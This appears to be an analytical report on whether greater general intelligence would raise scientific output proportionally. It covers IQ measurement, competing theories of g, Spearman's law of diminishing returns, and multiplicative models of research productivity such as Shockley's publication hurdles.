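# General intelligence and scientific productivity: would smarter minds produce proportionally more science?

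## What intelligence tests and counts of scientific work measure

The general factor of intelligence, or g, is a statistical summary of the regular finding that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Scores on these tests predict later school results strongly, and job performance and length of life more modestly, as Deary, Cox and Hill (2021) set out in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. A further question is whether scientific output would rise in proportion if people, or other minds, became much more intelligent.

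Writers on human enhancement ask whether smarter minds would produce more science because people may one day be able to raise their own ability. Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, doubted that anyone had yet done so, but thought that genetics, drugs or direct brain stimulation might make it possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated the value of a 1% improvement in every scientist's cognition. Forecasters of advanced AI ask because, if machines out-think scientists, the speed of research afterwards will depend partly on how much extra thinking adds to scientific output. Some writers are sceptical. The editorial *Why Real-World Problems Go Unresolved and What We Can Do about It* starts from the puzzle that IQs rose by more than 30 points in the 20th century while air pollution, inequality and the nuclear danger remained.

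All of them are comparing a number for intelligence with a number for science, and neither number is as plain as it looks.

### The positive manifold and g

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how spread out scores are. On a bell-shaped curve, about 68% of people fall within one SD of the average. A correlation measures how closely two quantities go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If two tests correlate at 0.5, people who score one SD above average on one test score, on average, half an SD above average on the other.

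The psychologist Charles Spearman worked with pupils at a village school in Berkshire, England. In 1904 Spearman, in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared how they did in six areas, two of them musical. The correlations were these:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | .83 | | | | | |
| English | .78 | .67 | | | | |
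| Maths | .70 | .67 | .64 | | | |
| Pitch discrimination | .66 | .65 | .54 | .45 | | |
| Musical talent | .63 | .57 | .51 | .51 | .40 | |
| Loading on g | .958 | .882 | .803 | .750 | .673 | .646 |

In a study that the economist Garett Jones retells in *Hive Mind*, every correlation between skills is positive, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Jones points out that the link between an ear for pitch and skill at maths is much less expected than the link between skill at Latin and skill at French.

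The bottom row comes from factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved variables that would reproduce a table like this one. In the simplest case there is one factor. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For classics and French the product is .958 × .882, or about .84, and the observed correlation is .83. For maths and pitch the product is .50 and the observed correlation is .45. The analyst chooses loadings that keep these differences small across the whole table, and the resulting factor is g.

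The square of a test's loading is the share of the differences among people on that test (the variance) that is associated with g. This share averages 63% across Spearman's six measures, which is high, probably because most of them are school subjects. Broader sets of tests give lower figures. The psychologist John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 data sets from the 20th century, including some by researchers who had claimed to find no general factor. Deary and colleagues report that he found positive correlations in all of them, and a general component that accounted for around 40% of the variance, sometimes more. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* gives the typical range as 40 to 60%.

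Part of that range comes from differences in method. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* used four tests from a large British health study, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.41. Principal components, a common technique, finds the weighted average of the scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, including variance that belongs to one test alone. It put g at 55% of the variance. A factor model, which counts only the variance the tests share, put g at 40% on the same tests. In a sample of 823 children who took the German version of a Wechsler test, *Revisiting the Factor Structure of the German WISC-V for Clinical Interpretability* put g at 30% of all variance and 57% of the variance that the subtests had in common.

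At least half of the variation in people's scores on mental tests usually lies outside g, in broad domains such as memory or verbal skill, in task-specific skills, and in measurement error. As Jones says, someone hiring a mathematician would want to know more than the candidate's IQ. But g doesn't depend much on who wrote the test. When a large group takes two different batteries, the two g factors correlate highly. Researchers haven't settled what produces g. It may be a summary of many interacting abilities, much as "general health" is a summary, rather than a cause of any of them (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024) make this case in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*).

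### From raw marks to an IQ score

IQ scores estimate where a person stands on g. Test makers begin with questions of graded difficulty. *Binet's Error* describes a question's difficulty as the proportion of people who get it right. The test makers give the whole set to a reference sample and convert each raw score into a rank among people of the same age. For example, a woman who beats 84% of her age group gets a score one SD above the average, because 84% of people on a normal curve lie below that point. On a scale with mean 100 and SD 15, her score is 115.

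The mean of 100 and the SD of 15 are conventions. Wechsler tests use an SD of 15, while *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* notes that the Stanford-Binet and Culture Fair tests use 16, and a few scales have used 24. A person two SDs above average, in roughly the top 2%, therefore has an IQ of 130, 132 or 148 depending on the test. There are also few people to rank at the top of the scale. With an SD of 15, only about one person in 740 scores 145 or more, so a reference sample of 2,000 would contain two or three.

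Ratios of IQ scores are therefore meaningless. Haier argues that someone with an IQ of 130 is not 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100, because the scale has no true zero. The textbook comparison is temperature. OnlineStatBook's *levels of measurement* notes that 40 °F looks like twice 20 °F, but if Fahrenheit had set his zero ten degrees higher, the same two temperatures would read 30 and 10, and one would look like three times the other. Similarly, if IQ tests had an average of 500 and an SD of 100, as some school tests do, the same two people would score 700 and 500, a difference of 40% instead of 30%.

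"1% more intelligent" has no fixed meaning either, because the size of the difference depends on the scale and the starting score. On the usual scale, 1% is one point for an average person, or a fifteenth of an SD, and a point and a half for someone at 150. On the 500-point scale, it is five points for an average person, or a twentieth of an SD.

IQ was originally a quotient. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* recounts that William Stern proposed in 1912 to divide a child's mental age by the child's actual age. Lewis Terman built the idea into the Stanford-Binet test of 1916. A ten-year-old who performed like a typical thirteen-year-old scored 130, so "30% ahead" had a meaning, though only in years of development. The quotient breaks down for adults, because a 40-year-old with an IQ of 200 would need a mental age of 80, which has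 no clear meaning. The rank-based method replaced it.

Specialists disagree about whether even differences between scores are meaningful. Haier calls IQ an interval scale, which would make a three-point step the same size everywhere, yet he also says that going from 100 to 103 is not the same as going from 133 to 136. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* argues that the scores are at best ordinal, meaning they can only rank people. This seems logically right, because the equal spacing comes from the normal curve that test makers impose, not from any measured quantity of intelligence.

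A true ratio scale might be possible for something narrower than intelligence, such as response speed. Arthur Jensen, a psychologist who wrote extensively on g, wanted to replace test scores with response times in milliseconds, which have a meaningful zero and can be compared as ratios. But a person who reacts in half the time is not obviously twice as intelligent, and it is even less clear that they would make twice as many discoveries.

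### A multiplier per SD

Intelligence test scores are ranks, so scientific output can't meaningfully be "in proportion" to them. We can instead ask by what factor expected output changes when ability is one standard deviation (SD) higher. This report calls that factor the multiplier per SD. For example, if people at IQ 130 produce on average 1.5 times as many papers as people at IQ 115, the multiplier over that range is 1.5.

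If each additional SD of intelligence multiplied scientific output by 1.5, two SDs would multiply it by 2.25 and three by about 3.4, while a single IQ point would add about 2.7%. But the multiplier may vary with the level of intelligence. According to the threshold hypothesis, for instance, more intelligence adds nothing to creative achievement above some level, often put near IQ 120, so the multiplier there would be 1. The multiplier could also grow towards the top of the range.

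The SD in the restated question is that of the general population, 15 points, and this needs specifying because scientists as a group vary less. The question has no answer for a mind that outscored everyone in the reference sample, because that mind's only rank would be "above the rest".

### Counting science

Counts of scientific output, unlike IQ scores, have a true zero, so twenty papers are twice as many as ten. They may not represent twice as much science, though, and each of the usual counts is flawed in a different way.

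Papers are the easiest scientific output to count. A simple tally gives a routine measurement the same weight as a major discovery, and it counts a ten-author paper ten times unless each author gets only a share of the credit. Publishing habits also differ so much between fields, such as mathematics and biomedicine, that comparing their paper counts is not very informative.

Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, measure something closer to importance, or at least attention. Older papers and papers in big fields tend to collect more of them, as do reviews and papers describing useful methods, and authors cite some work only to refute it. Patents record inventions that somebody wanted to protect legally. They miss nearly all of pure mathematics and much basic science, and include many inventions that nobody ever used. Prizes probably come closest to what most people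 mean by great science, but they are so rare that any study of them covers only a handful of people, and committees often award them decades after the work.

By any count, a few people produce much of the total, and many of those who publish do so only once or twice. Consider an invented group of ten researchers with 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 10 and 25 papers. One person wrote half of the fifty papers. The average is five papers and the median is two. If the top researcher doubled her output, the average would rise by 50% and the median would stay the same. The multiplier per SD is a ratio of averages, so it depends heavily on a few prolific people, and in a small sample it can change a good deal if one of them is added or left out. Modeling output requires estimating how much of the skew comes from ability and how much from cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources and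 recognition that produce more success.

### Differences, gains and the pace of science

Studies that compare scientists' test scores with their scientific records measure differences between people, whereas enhancement would be a gain within the same person or population. Even a well-measured multiplier from such studies therefore doesn't settle how much enhancement would raise scientific output. A scientist with a higher score may also have had better schooling and better mentors, and a drug that raised a colleague's score to match would supply neither.

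People largely keep their rank on intelligence tests as they age. Deary and colleagues report that scores at age 11 correlate at 0.6 to 0.7 with scores at about 80. But average performance on reasoning and speed tests falls from young or middle adulthood onwards. IQ scores don't show this decline because test makers compare 80-year-olds with other 80-year-olds. *Binet's Error* goes further, arguing that developmental change and individual differences are related to different mechanisms.

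Gains are also harder to measure. Haier imagines a student who takes a college entrance test while ill and again when well. The second score is higher, but the student's ability has not changed, and the second score is a better estimate of it. Practice can also raise retest scores, and people selected for low scores tend to score closer to the average when retested, even without treatment. If everyone did improve by the same amount, their ranks would not change, and a publisher who calculated new norms would set the average back to 100.

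A real gain in intelligence could increase scientific output by two routes. More people might become able to do research (the entry effect), and each researcher might produce more (the output effect). These effects can differ greatly in size. If research required an IQ of 130 (no such threshold exists, but it simplifies the arithmetic), about 2.3% of people would qualify. A five-point gain for everyone would raise that to 4.8%, more than doubling the pool. With an output multiplier of 1.5 per SD, and if a gain had the same effect as a difference of that size between people, each existing researcher would produce only about 14% more. The newcomers would all score just above the threshold, so by the same multiplier they would each produce less than the established researchers. They would also need posts and laboratories, which a rise in test scores does not create. A study that follows working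 scientists can at best detect the output effect, because its sample excludes the people who would have entered.

One scientist's output also differs from the pace of science as a whole. This is clearest with prizes, since there would still be one Nobel Prize in physics a year if every physicist became far more capable overnight. Credit for priority works similarly. A chemist who solves a problem six months before her rival gets the paper and most of the citations, but the result arrives only six months sooner. Adding up individual advantages would overstate the benefit to science in such cases, but would understate it when a new technique raises the output of thousands of laboratories, because hardly any of that gain appears in the inventor's own list of papers.

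## Theories of g and what they imply about raising it

A treatment that improved people's scores on one kind of mental test might also make them better at other mental work, including research. That depends on why scores on different tests correlate. Psychologists have proposed four main explanations, and a treatment that would improve all mental work under one of them might improve almost nothing beyond the original kind of test under another.

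### One common cause

Spearman thought that people differ in a kind of mental energy that every test draws on. In the simplest version, with everything in SD units,

score on a test = (loading × g) + a part specific to that test

and the specific parts are unrelated to one another, so two tests correlate only because g enters both. If both have loadings of 0.7, raising someone's g by one SD would raise both scores by 0.7 SD, along with performance on any other task that depends on g as heavily. Coaching that raised only the specific part of one test would leave everything else where it was.

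This is the most hopeful theory for anyone who wants smarter scientists, since a single change would affect every task that loads on g. Research presumably does, though we can't learn how strongly from a battery of mental tests. But nobody has found what to change. Arthur Jensen, who didn't think g was an ability or a process, proposed that people differ in the speed of their mental operations, which would affect all of their more specific abilities. Hans Eysenck emphasised how efficiently nerves transmit signals. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, reviewed the candidates and found none sufficient. One of the more promising, the integrity of the white matter that connects distant brain regions, explains about 10% of the variance in g.

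They also point out that damage to particular brain areas can impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, or the reverse, which is odd if people use one general ability for both. A defender of g can answer that the damage impairs specific abilities but not g, so a person's mental speed could stay the same while one ability fails. That seems a fair defense of Jensen's version of g, but a drug developer who accepted it would still need to know what determines mental speed.

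### Many small elements

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without any general ability. He supposed that the mind contains many small independent elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a random sample of them, so tests correlate because their samples overlap.

If two tests each use a random 500 of 1,000 equally important bonds, they share 250 on average, and their correlation is 250/500, or 0.5. Every pair among ten such tests would correlate at about 0.5, although all ten would share only about one bond.

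A treatment would have to improve bonds, and any task, including research, would benefit to the extent that it used the improved ones. If the treatment improved all 500 bonds behind the first test equally, the second test would gain half as much as the first, because it uses half of them. The second test would gain nothing if the treatment improved only the 250 bonds it doesn't use. Helping every task would require changes across most of the pool.

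Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), summarise three objections that Jensen and Eysenck raised to Thomson's theory. First, the theory predicts high g loadings for complex tests, which sample many bonds, but some very narrow tests also have high loadings. Second, some similar-looking tasks, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly, while some tasks that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, the theory predicts that brain damage will cause general impairment, but the impairment is sometimes very specific. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (2017), are unsure how robust the facts behind these objections are. They think some overlap between tests is inevitable in any case, because it appears impossible to build a test that measures strictly one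 thing.

### Abilities that help each other grow

The 2006 paper by van der Maas and colleagues offered a different explanation, mutualism, which borrows its mathematics from ecology. Abilities start out unrelated, and each one helps the others to develop. A child with a better short-term memory can work out better strategies, for example, and better strategies make the memory more efficient. For each ability i, the growth equation is

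dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other abilities j. Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability, aᵢ sets how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit that its own resources impose (the size of the relevant neural systems, say), and Mᵢⱼ is the strength with which ability j helps ability i. With the first term alone, the ability would follow an S-shaped curve and stop at Kᵢ. With both terms, growth stops when

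xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so the adult level is the ability's own resources plus the help it gets from the rest.

Suppose there are three abilities, memory, reasoning and vocabulary, and every M equals 0.2. Someone with resources of 10 for each reaches 16.67 on all three, because 10 + 0.2 × (16.67 + 16.67) = 16.67. Increasing the resources for reasoning to 11 raises reasoning by 1.11, to 17.78, and raises memory and vocabulary by 0.28 each, to 16.94.

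If the three resources vary independently across a population, each with a variance of 1, the abilities still correlate at 0.5. Each ability is 1.11 times its own resource plus 0.28 times each of the other two, so its variance is 1.11² + 0.28² + 0.28², or about 1.39. The covariance of any two abilities is (1.11 × 0.28) + (0.28 × 1.11) + (0.28 × 0.28), or about 0.69, which gives a correlation of 0.69/1.39 = 0.5. Factor analysis of these people would find a g with a loading of 0.71 on each ability, although no quantity in the model corresponds to it.

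van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities and links of only 0.05. The correlations again came out close to 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted the data well. The result survived when they let the links vary so that about 5% were negative.

In the three-ability example, a treatment that added to the resources for reasoning would raise memory by a quarter as much as reasoning. Comparisons between people would suggest half as much, since the correlation is 0.5. That prediction is too high because people who reason well also tend to have good resources for memory and vocabulary, which helped improve their reasoning, and the treatment doesn't supply those. With sixteen abilities and links of 0.05, the correlation is about the same, but each of the other abilities would gain only a sixth as much as the treated one. Kan and colleagues note that the links can also be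 sparse or one-way. Improving an ability that receives help from others but gives none would then leave the others unchanged.

Strengthening the links would do much more. If every M in the example rose from 0.2 to 0.25, the first person's three abilities would all rise from 16.67 to 20. At 0.5 they would grow without limit, which the ecologist Robert May called an "orgy of mutual benefaction". Nobody takes this result as realistic, so the equations are a poor guide to abilities far above the present range.

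Adult levels in this model don't depend on the starting levels or on the speeds aᵢ, so a programme that only gave children a head start would have no effect by adulthood. The correlations between adults' abilities may also be left over from childhood, when the abilities strengthened one another. If so, improving one ability in a 40-year-old chemist might not improve the others at all.

There is some direct evidence for mutual help. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Rogier Kievit and colleagues, 2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model described the changes better than a g model or an investment model, in which people use reasoning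 ability to acquire knowledge. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight, and showed by simulation that data of this kind could have favoured the rival models. I think this is the best evidence that any of the four theories has for its particular mechanism. But both studies were observational, and good teaching in every subject could produce some of the same pattern.

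Other findings fit mutualism less well. The tests with the highest g loadings also tend to be the most heritable. To reproduce this, van der Maas and colleagues had to add small correlations, of 0.01 to 0.09, between the genetic parts of the resources, which partly reintroduces a common cause. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable from the age of three, whereas under mutualism the correlations should build up through childhood. In the 2006 simulations, however, the build-up finished very early when the links were set to 0.065 instead of 0.05. That answers the objection, but a model this flexible is hard to refute.

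### Shared bottlenecks

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway proposed in 2016, builds on Thomson's theory. It holds that solving a test question takes several processes. Some are specific to one domain, such as verbal or spatial work, and others are executive, such as keeping a goal in mind or suppressing a tempting wrong answer. One of their examples asks for the next number after 2, 4 and 8, and the options don't include 16. To reach the answer, 14, people have to drop the obvious rule and look for another. Executive processes are involved in a much wider range of questions than verbal or spatial ones are, so they produce most of the correlation between domains. But no single process is involved in every question on every test.

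In this theory, a strength in one domain can't make up for a weakness in another, as it can in Thomson's model, where bonds add up. For each domain, the model adds up a(θ − b) across the processes involved, where θ is the person's level on a process, b is the difficulty of that part of the question, and a is how sharply success depends on the process. If the sum is z, the chance of getting through that part is eᶻ/(1 + eᶻ). The model multiplies these chances across domains to get the chance of solving the whole question.

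A person with a 50% chance of getting through the executive part of a verbal puzzle and a 90% chance of getting through the verbal part solves it 45% of the time. Raising her executive chance to 90% would take her to 81%, while perfecting her verbal skill would take her only to 50%. A colleague with a 95% chance on the executive part and 50% on the verbal part succeeds 47.5% of the time, and even flawless executive processes would raise that only to 50%.

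A treatment that improved executive processes would therefore help with many tasks, including research and tests, but the benefit would shrink as other things became the bottleneck. If a scientist's executive processes are already almost certain to be good enough for a problem, improving them barely raises her chance of solving it, so there is more room for improvement on harder problems. A scientist who usually fails because she loses track of complicated arguments would gain more than one who usually fails because she lacks some piece of knowledge.

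*Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* cites as a strength of process-overlap theory that it shows what enhancement should target. That target is less clear than this suggests, because researchers have found relatively low correlations among tasks that are supposed to measure executive processes, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, card sorting, and remembering words while reading sentences aloud. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* says that, according to the theory, one executive process can't make up for another, although the theory's 2016 equation adds processes together within a domain, which would let a strong one offset a weak one. If executive processes can't make up for each other, a treatment would have to improve several of them at once.

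*A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016), one reply to Kovacs and Conway, argues that their theory supports g theory. The two theories have fairly similar practical implications. If most hard tasks use the same few executive processes, improving all of those processes would look much like raising g, at least until other bottlenecks limited performance.

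### Why good fit doesn't settle it

Finding a general factor does not test these theories, because factor analysis can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test whenever all the correlations in a table are positive. Kovacs and Conway stress that this is a mathematical necessity with an algebraic proof.

Rival theories can imply the same correlations as a g model, so a close fit between that model and the data doesn't rule them out. A mutualism model with equal links and a one-factor model with equal loadings predict the same correlations. On sampling theory and g, Kovacs and Conway quote the statistician David Bartholomew and colleagues, who concluded that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two". Models of real test batteries need group factors as well as g, such as verbal and spatial factors, and mutualism can also produce the correlation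 patterns that those factors describe. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated four clusters of abilities, with strong links inside clusters and weak links between them. A standard model with four group factors and a general factor fitted the results well, although the simulation contained no such factors.

These models predict very different effects from a treatment. In each case below, the tests correlate at about 0.5 before treatment.

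| Source of the correlation | What the treatment improves | Gain on another test per point gained on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause, equal loadings | g | 1 |
| Common cause, equal loadings | the specific part of the first test | 0 |
| Sampling, each test using half the bonds | all the bonds behind the first test | 0.5 |
| Sampling, each test using half the bonds | only bonds that the other test doesn't use | 0 |
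| Mutualism, three abilities | resources for the first ability | 0.25 |
| Mutualism, sixteen abilities | resources for the first ability | 0.17 |

In January 2026, *The shared variance amongst the measures of individual differences and trait EI* described the existence of g as largely undisputed. That's right if g means the statistical factor. Researchers disagree about whether g causes test scores, as temperature causes the readings of several thermometers, or only summarises them, like an economic index. Van der Maas and colleagues drew the comparison with an index in 2017. An index of company performance rises only if the companies improve. Kovacs and Conway (2019) argue that IQ is such an index.

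We also can't tell from an ability's g loading whether improving it would improve other abilities. In another of the 2006 simulations, one ability had the highest g loading both when it strongly influenced all the others and when they strongly influenced it. Improving that ability would help all the others in the first version but very little in the second. Van der Maas and colleagues therefore warned that training working memory or mental speed might not raise general intelligence, however strongly these correlate with g.

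All of these mechanisms may well operate together, as van der Maas and colleagues allow. I think the case for a single cause that one treatment could raise is weak, mainly because a century of searching hasn't found one. But executive processes, or some general feature of brain health, could still be broad enough to matter for a lot of scientific work.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

The discussion so far has assumed that tests correlate equally strongly at every level of ability. In 1927 Spearman suggested that they correlate less among people with high ability. This is called the "law of diminishing returns", a misleading name because the law is about correlations among tests, not about whether extra intelligence brings less and less benefit.

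*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. The researchers divided them into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test, then analyzed each group's scores on seven other tests. The first principal component accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. If every pair of tests within a group were equally correlated, the correlations would be about 0.34 for the low scorers and 0.26 for the high scorers. Dividing the children by spatial or numerical scores gave differences in the same direction.

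Other results are mixed. A meta-analysis supported the trend, but *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* notes that only a little more than half of its studies confirmed the law directly, and that critics faulted the meta-analysis for leaving out recent studies with newer methods. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at seven, nine and ten. The first component explained more variance in the low-ability group at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant.

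Some of the effect may be an artefact. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated tests on which some people do badly because they are ill, unmotivated or confused by the language. A disturbance like this lowers all of a person's scores together, which makes the tests look more closely related among low scorers than they are. Tests that are too easy can make correlations among high scorers look too low, because the ablest people all get nearly full marks and their real differences don't show. Correlations also shrink in any group selected for high scores, because its members differ less from one another (range restriction), so low correlations among scientists wouldn't by themselves confirm the law.

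Process overlap theory predicts a real effect, because weak executive processes cause most of the failures on every kind of test and mostly hide people's particular strengths. When executive processes are strong, the causes of failure vary from person to person. Two scientists with the same very high IQ could then have quite different abilities, and their IQ would be a weaker guide to which problems each could solve. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* suggests something similar for schoolwork, that g might matter more for achievement at low ability and broad abilities such as working memory might matter more at high ability.

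I think the law is probably real but fairly weak. Even among the Irish high scorers, the first component accounted for more than a third of the variance, so one number still carried a lot of information. But they were high scorers among ordinary schoolchildren. Treating ability as one quantity is a rougher approximation for them than for their classmates, and it may not hold for people with one-in-ten-thousand ability.

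### Factors and mechanisms

Factor analysis starts from correlations, which exist only where people differ. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think and would still have mental limitations but would no longer have a g. Jensen similarly wrote that one could discover a process by observing one person, but a factor only by observing a number of people.

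People who do well on vocabulary tests tend to do well at rotating shapes in their heads, but this is a pattern across a population. It doesn't imply that any one person uses the same ability for both. Similarly, van der Maas and colleagues observed in 2017 that we could learn that practice explains most of the differences between chess players and still not know how anyone plays chess.

Factor analysis can also miss an ability that everyone needs. Kovacs and Conway describe a puzzle made of coloured triangles, which nobody can reliably solve without telling the colours apart. Colour vision would explain almost none of the differences in scores among people with normal sight, but it could explain a large part of them among people with impaired colour vision. A treatment might therefore make scientists much more productive by improving an ability that shows no loading on g because everyone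 tested was about equally bad at it.

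## Models that link ability to scientific output

Even a treatment that improved every ability research depends on could increase scientific output by a little or a lot, depending on how output varies with ability. Models of this relation that give similar results over the ordinary range of ability can give very different results for a large gain in ability.

### Four possible shapes

Suppose researchers at a starting level of ability write ten papers in a decade, and researchers one SD above them write fifteen. At least four kinds of curve fit these figures. In a linear relation, each further SD adds another five papers. In an exponential relation, each SD multiplies output by 1.5. In a saturating relation, each SD adds less than the last (half as much in the table below), so output approaches a ceiling. In a threshold relation, ability adds nothing beyond a certain point, here one SD above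 the start.

| SDs above the start | Threshold | Saturating | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 19.4 | 30 | 50.6 |

At two SDs, a study would need a large sample to tell these curves apart, because a few prolific people affect the averages so much. At four SDs, the exponential prediction is more than three times the threshold prediction. Only the exponential curve multiplies output by the same factor with each SD. By the fourth SD, that factor has fallen to 1.2 on the linear curve and almost 1 on the saturating curve.

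### Shockley's hurdles

The best-known argument for something like the exponential curve comes from William Shockley, a physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later became notorious for advocating eugenics. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he collected publication records from Los Alamos, Brookhaven and other laboratories and reported that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they speak or run a mile.

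The counts roughly followed a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the counts formed a bell curve. To explain this, Shockley listed eight things a scientist must do to publish a paper, which Wang and Barabási (2021), in *The Science of Science*, call hurdles. She has to find a good problem, make progress on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, learn from criticism, submit the paper, and make the changes the journal wants. If her chances of clearing the hurdles are p₁ to p₈, her rate of publication is proportional to

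p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ × p₇ × p₈

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend to follow a bell curve.

A scientist who is 50% better than average at all eight hurdles publishes about 26 times as much as the average scientist (1.5⁸), while one who is 50% better at a single hurdle publishes only 1.5 times as much. The effect of greater intelligence depends on how many hurdles it helps with. Intelligence probably helps with finding problems, solving them, recognising results and writing, but less with the determination to resubmit a rejected paper. A treatment that improved four of the eight by 10% each would raise output by 46%, and one that improved all eight by 10% would more than double it.

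These gains can't continue forever because no probability exceeds 1. A scientist with a 50% chance at every hurdle publishes 0.4% of what she attempts, and a perfect record would multiply her output by 256. But a scientist with a 90% chance at every hurdle already publishes 43%, so a perfect record would multiply her output by only 2.3. Taken literally, the hurdle model resembles the exponential curve for people with a lot of room to improve and the saturating curve for people who are already very good. Some hurdles may really be rates, such as the number of good problems someone thinks of in a year, and those have no obvious ceiling.

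The model also leaves out collaboration. Readers of McGill's blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* pointed out that a poor writer with good ideas can find a co-author who writes well. If a colleague already makes up for a person's weakest ability, a treatment that fixed it would add less than the product suggests.

A lognormal curve also excludes people who publish nothing. *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968) illustrates Shockley's findings with a typical laboratory where more than a third of the staff published no papers in four years. A treatment that led some of them to publish occasionally would raise output, but a model of active authors can't account for that increase.

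### Jensen and Simonton on genius

The idea that achievement is a product of several traits is older than Shockley's paper. Johnson and Bouchard (2014) quote Francis Galton, who wrote in the 19th century of a "triple event" of ability, zeal and capacity for hard labour. Jensen (1996), in *Giftedness and Genius*, offered a similar formula in what he called a think-piece:

genius = high ability × high productivity × high creativity

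Jensen equated ability with g. He attributed productivity to a natural stimulation of the brain, partly because one study had found a correlation of 0.37 between professors' publication rates and their levels of uric acid, which resembles caffeine. He linked creativity to psychoticism, a personality trait that includes impulsiveness and coldness towards other people. These biological proposals are speculative, but the case for multiplying the three traits doesn't depend on them. Multiplying several traits that each follow a bell curve can produce a distribution with a very long upper tail. Jensen noted that counts of publications, patents and musical compositions all have such tails, and that the logarithms of these counts roughly follow a bell curve.

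If scientific output is the product of several traits, greater ability adds the most papers for people who already produce the most. A treatment that raised the ability term by 20% would give one extra paper to someone who would otherwise write five, and twenty to someone who would otherwise write a hundred. If the traits were added instead, the same increase in ability would give both people the same number of extra papers.

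Jensen's formula doesn't specify how much a given rise in IQ would raise the ability term. IQ has no true zero, so we first have to convert the score into a quantity that does, and whether the relation is linear, exponential or something else depends on the conversion we choose. Jensen also called giftedness a "threshold trait" for genius. Read strictly, that means ability above the threshold adds nothing, which contradicts the formula. He may have meant only that the other traits achieve little without high ability. Long-term follow-ups of gifted children provide a better test of the threshold hypothesis than his essay does.

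Jensen's main example compares the mathematicians G. H. Hardy, who won many scholarships and became a Cambridge professor, and Srinivasa Ramanujan, who flunked out of school twice and was largely self-taught. When Hardy scored mathematicians out of 100 for natural ability, he gave himself 25, David Hilbert 80 and Ramanujan 100. Jensen thought Hardy matched Ramanujan in learning and using advanced techniques, but that Ramanujan was better at inventing theorems. If so, a treatment that improved test performance might produce more mathematicians like Hardy but not more like Ramanujan. This is only an anecdote, but many more mathematicians like Hardy would still be valuable.

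The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton also favours a multiplicative model. His *Talent Development as a Multidimensional, Multiplicative, and Dynamic Process* argues against treating talent as one fixed, inherited quantity whose parts add up. If the parts multiply, raising general ability does nothing for someone who completely lacks another essential component. The essential components can also differ between fields, so Simonton's account gives less reason than Jensen's to expect the same multiplier in mathematics and in field biology.

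### From a correlation to a multiplier

We can estimate a multiplier per SD without knowing which traits multiply, if the logarithm of output rises in a straight line with ability. Let z be a researcher's ability in SDs from the average, and L the natural logarithm of her output. If s is the SD of L and r is the correlation between z and L, the best straight-line prediction is

L = average L + r × s × z

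One extra SD of ability adds r × s to the logarithm. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original quantity, so

multiplier per SD = e^(r × s)

where e is about 2.718. This is the multiplier for median output, and also for average output if the scatter around the line is the same at every level of ability. For a gain of k SDs, the multiplier is e^(k × r × s). Two illustrative cases, with values chosen for the arithmetic, show how much the result can vary:

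| r | s | Share of variance in log output | Multiplier per SD | Multiplier over four SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 4% | 1.22 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 16% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In the second case, ability accounts for only 16% of the variance in log output, yet a four-SD increase in ability multiplies output almost sevenfold because scientific output varies so much. When s is 1.2, a researcher one SD above the average in log output produces 3.3 times as much as the median researcher, so ability can have a large effect even if it explains only a modest share of the variation. For sprinters' running speeds, s might be 0.05, so even a perfect correlation would give a multiplier of only 1.05 per SD.

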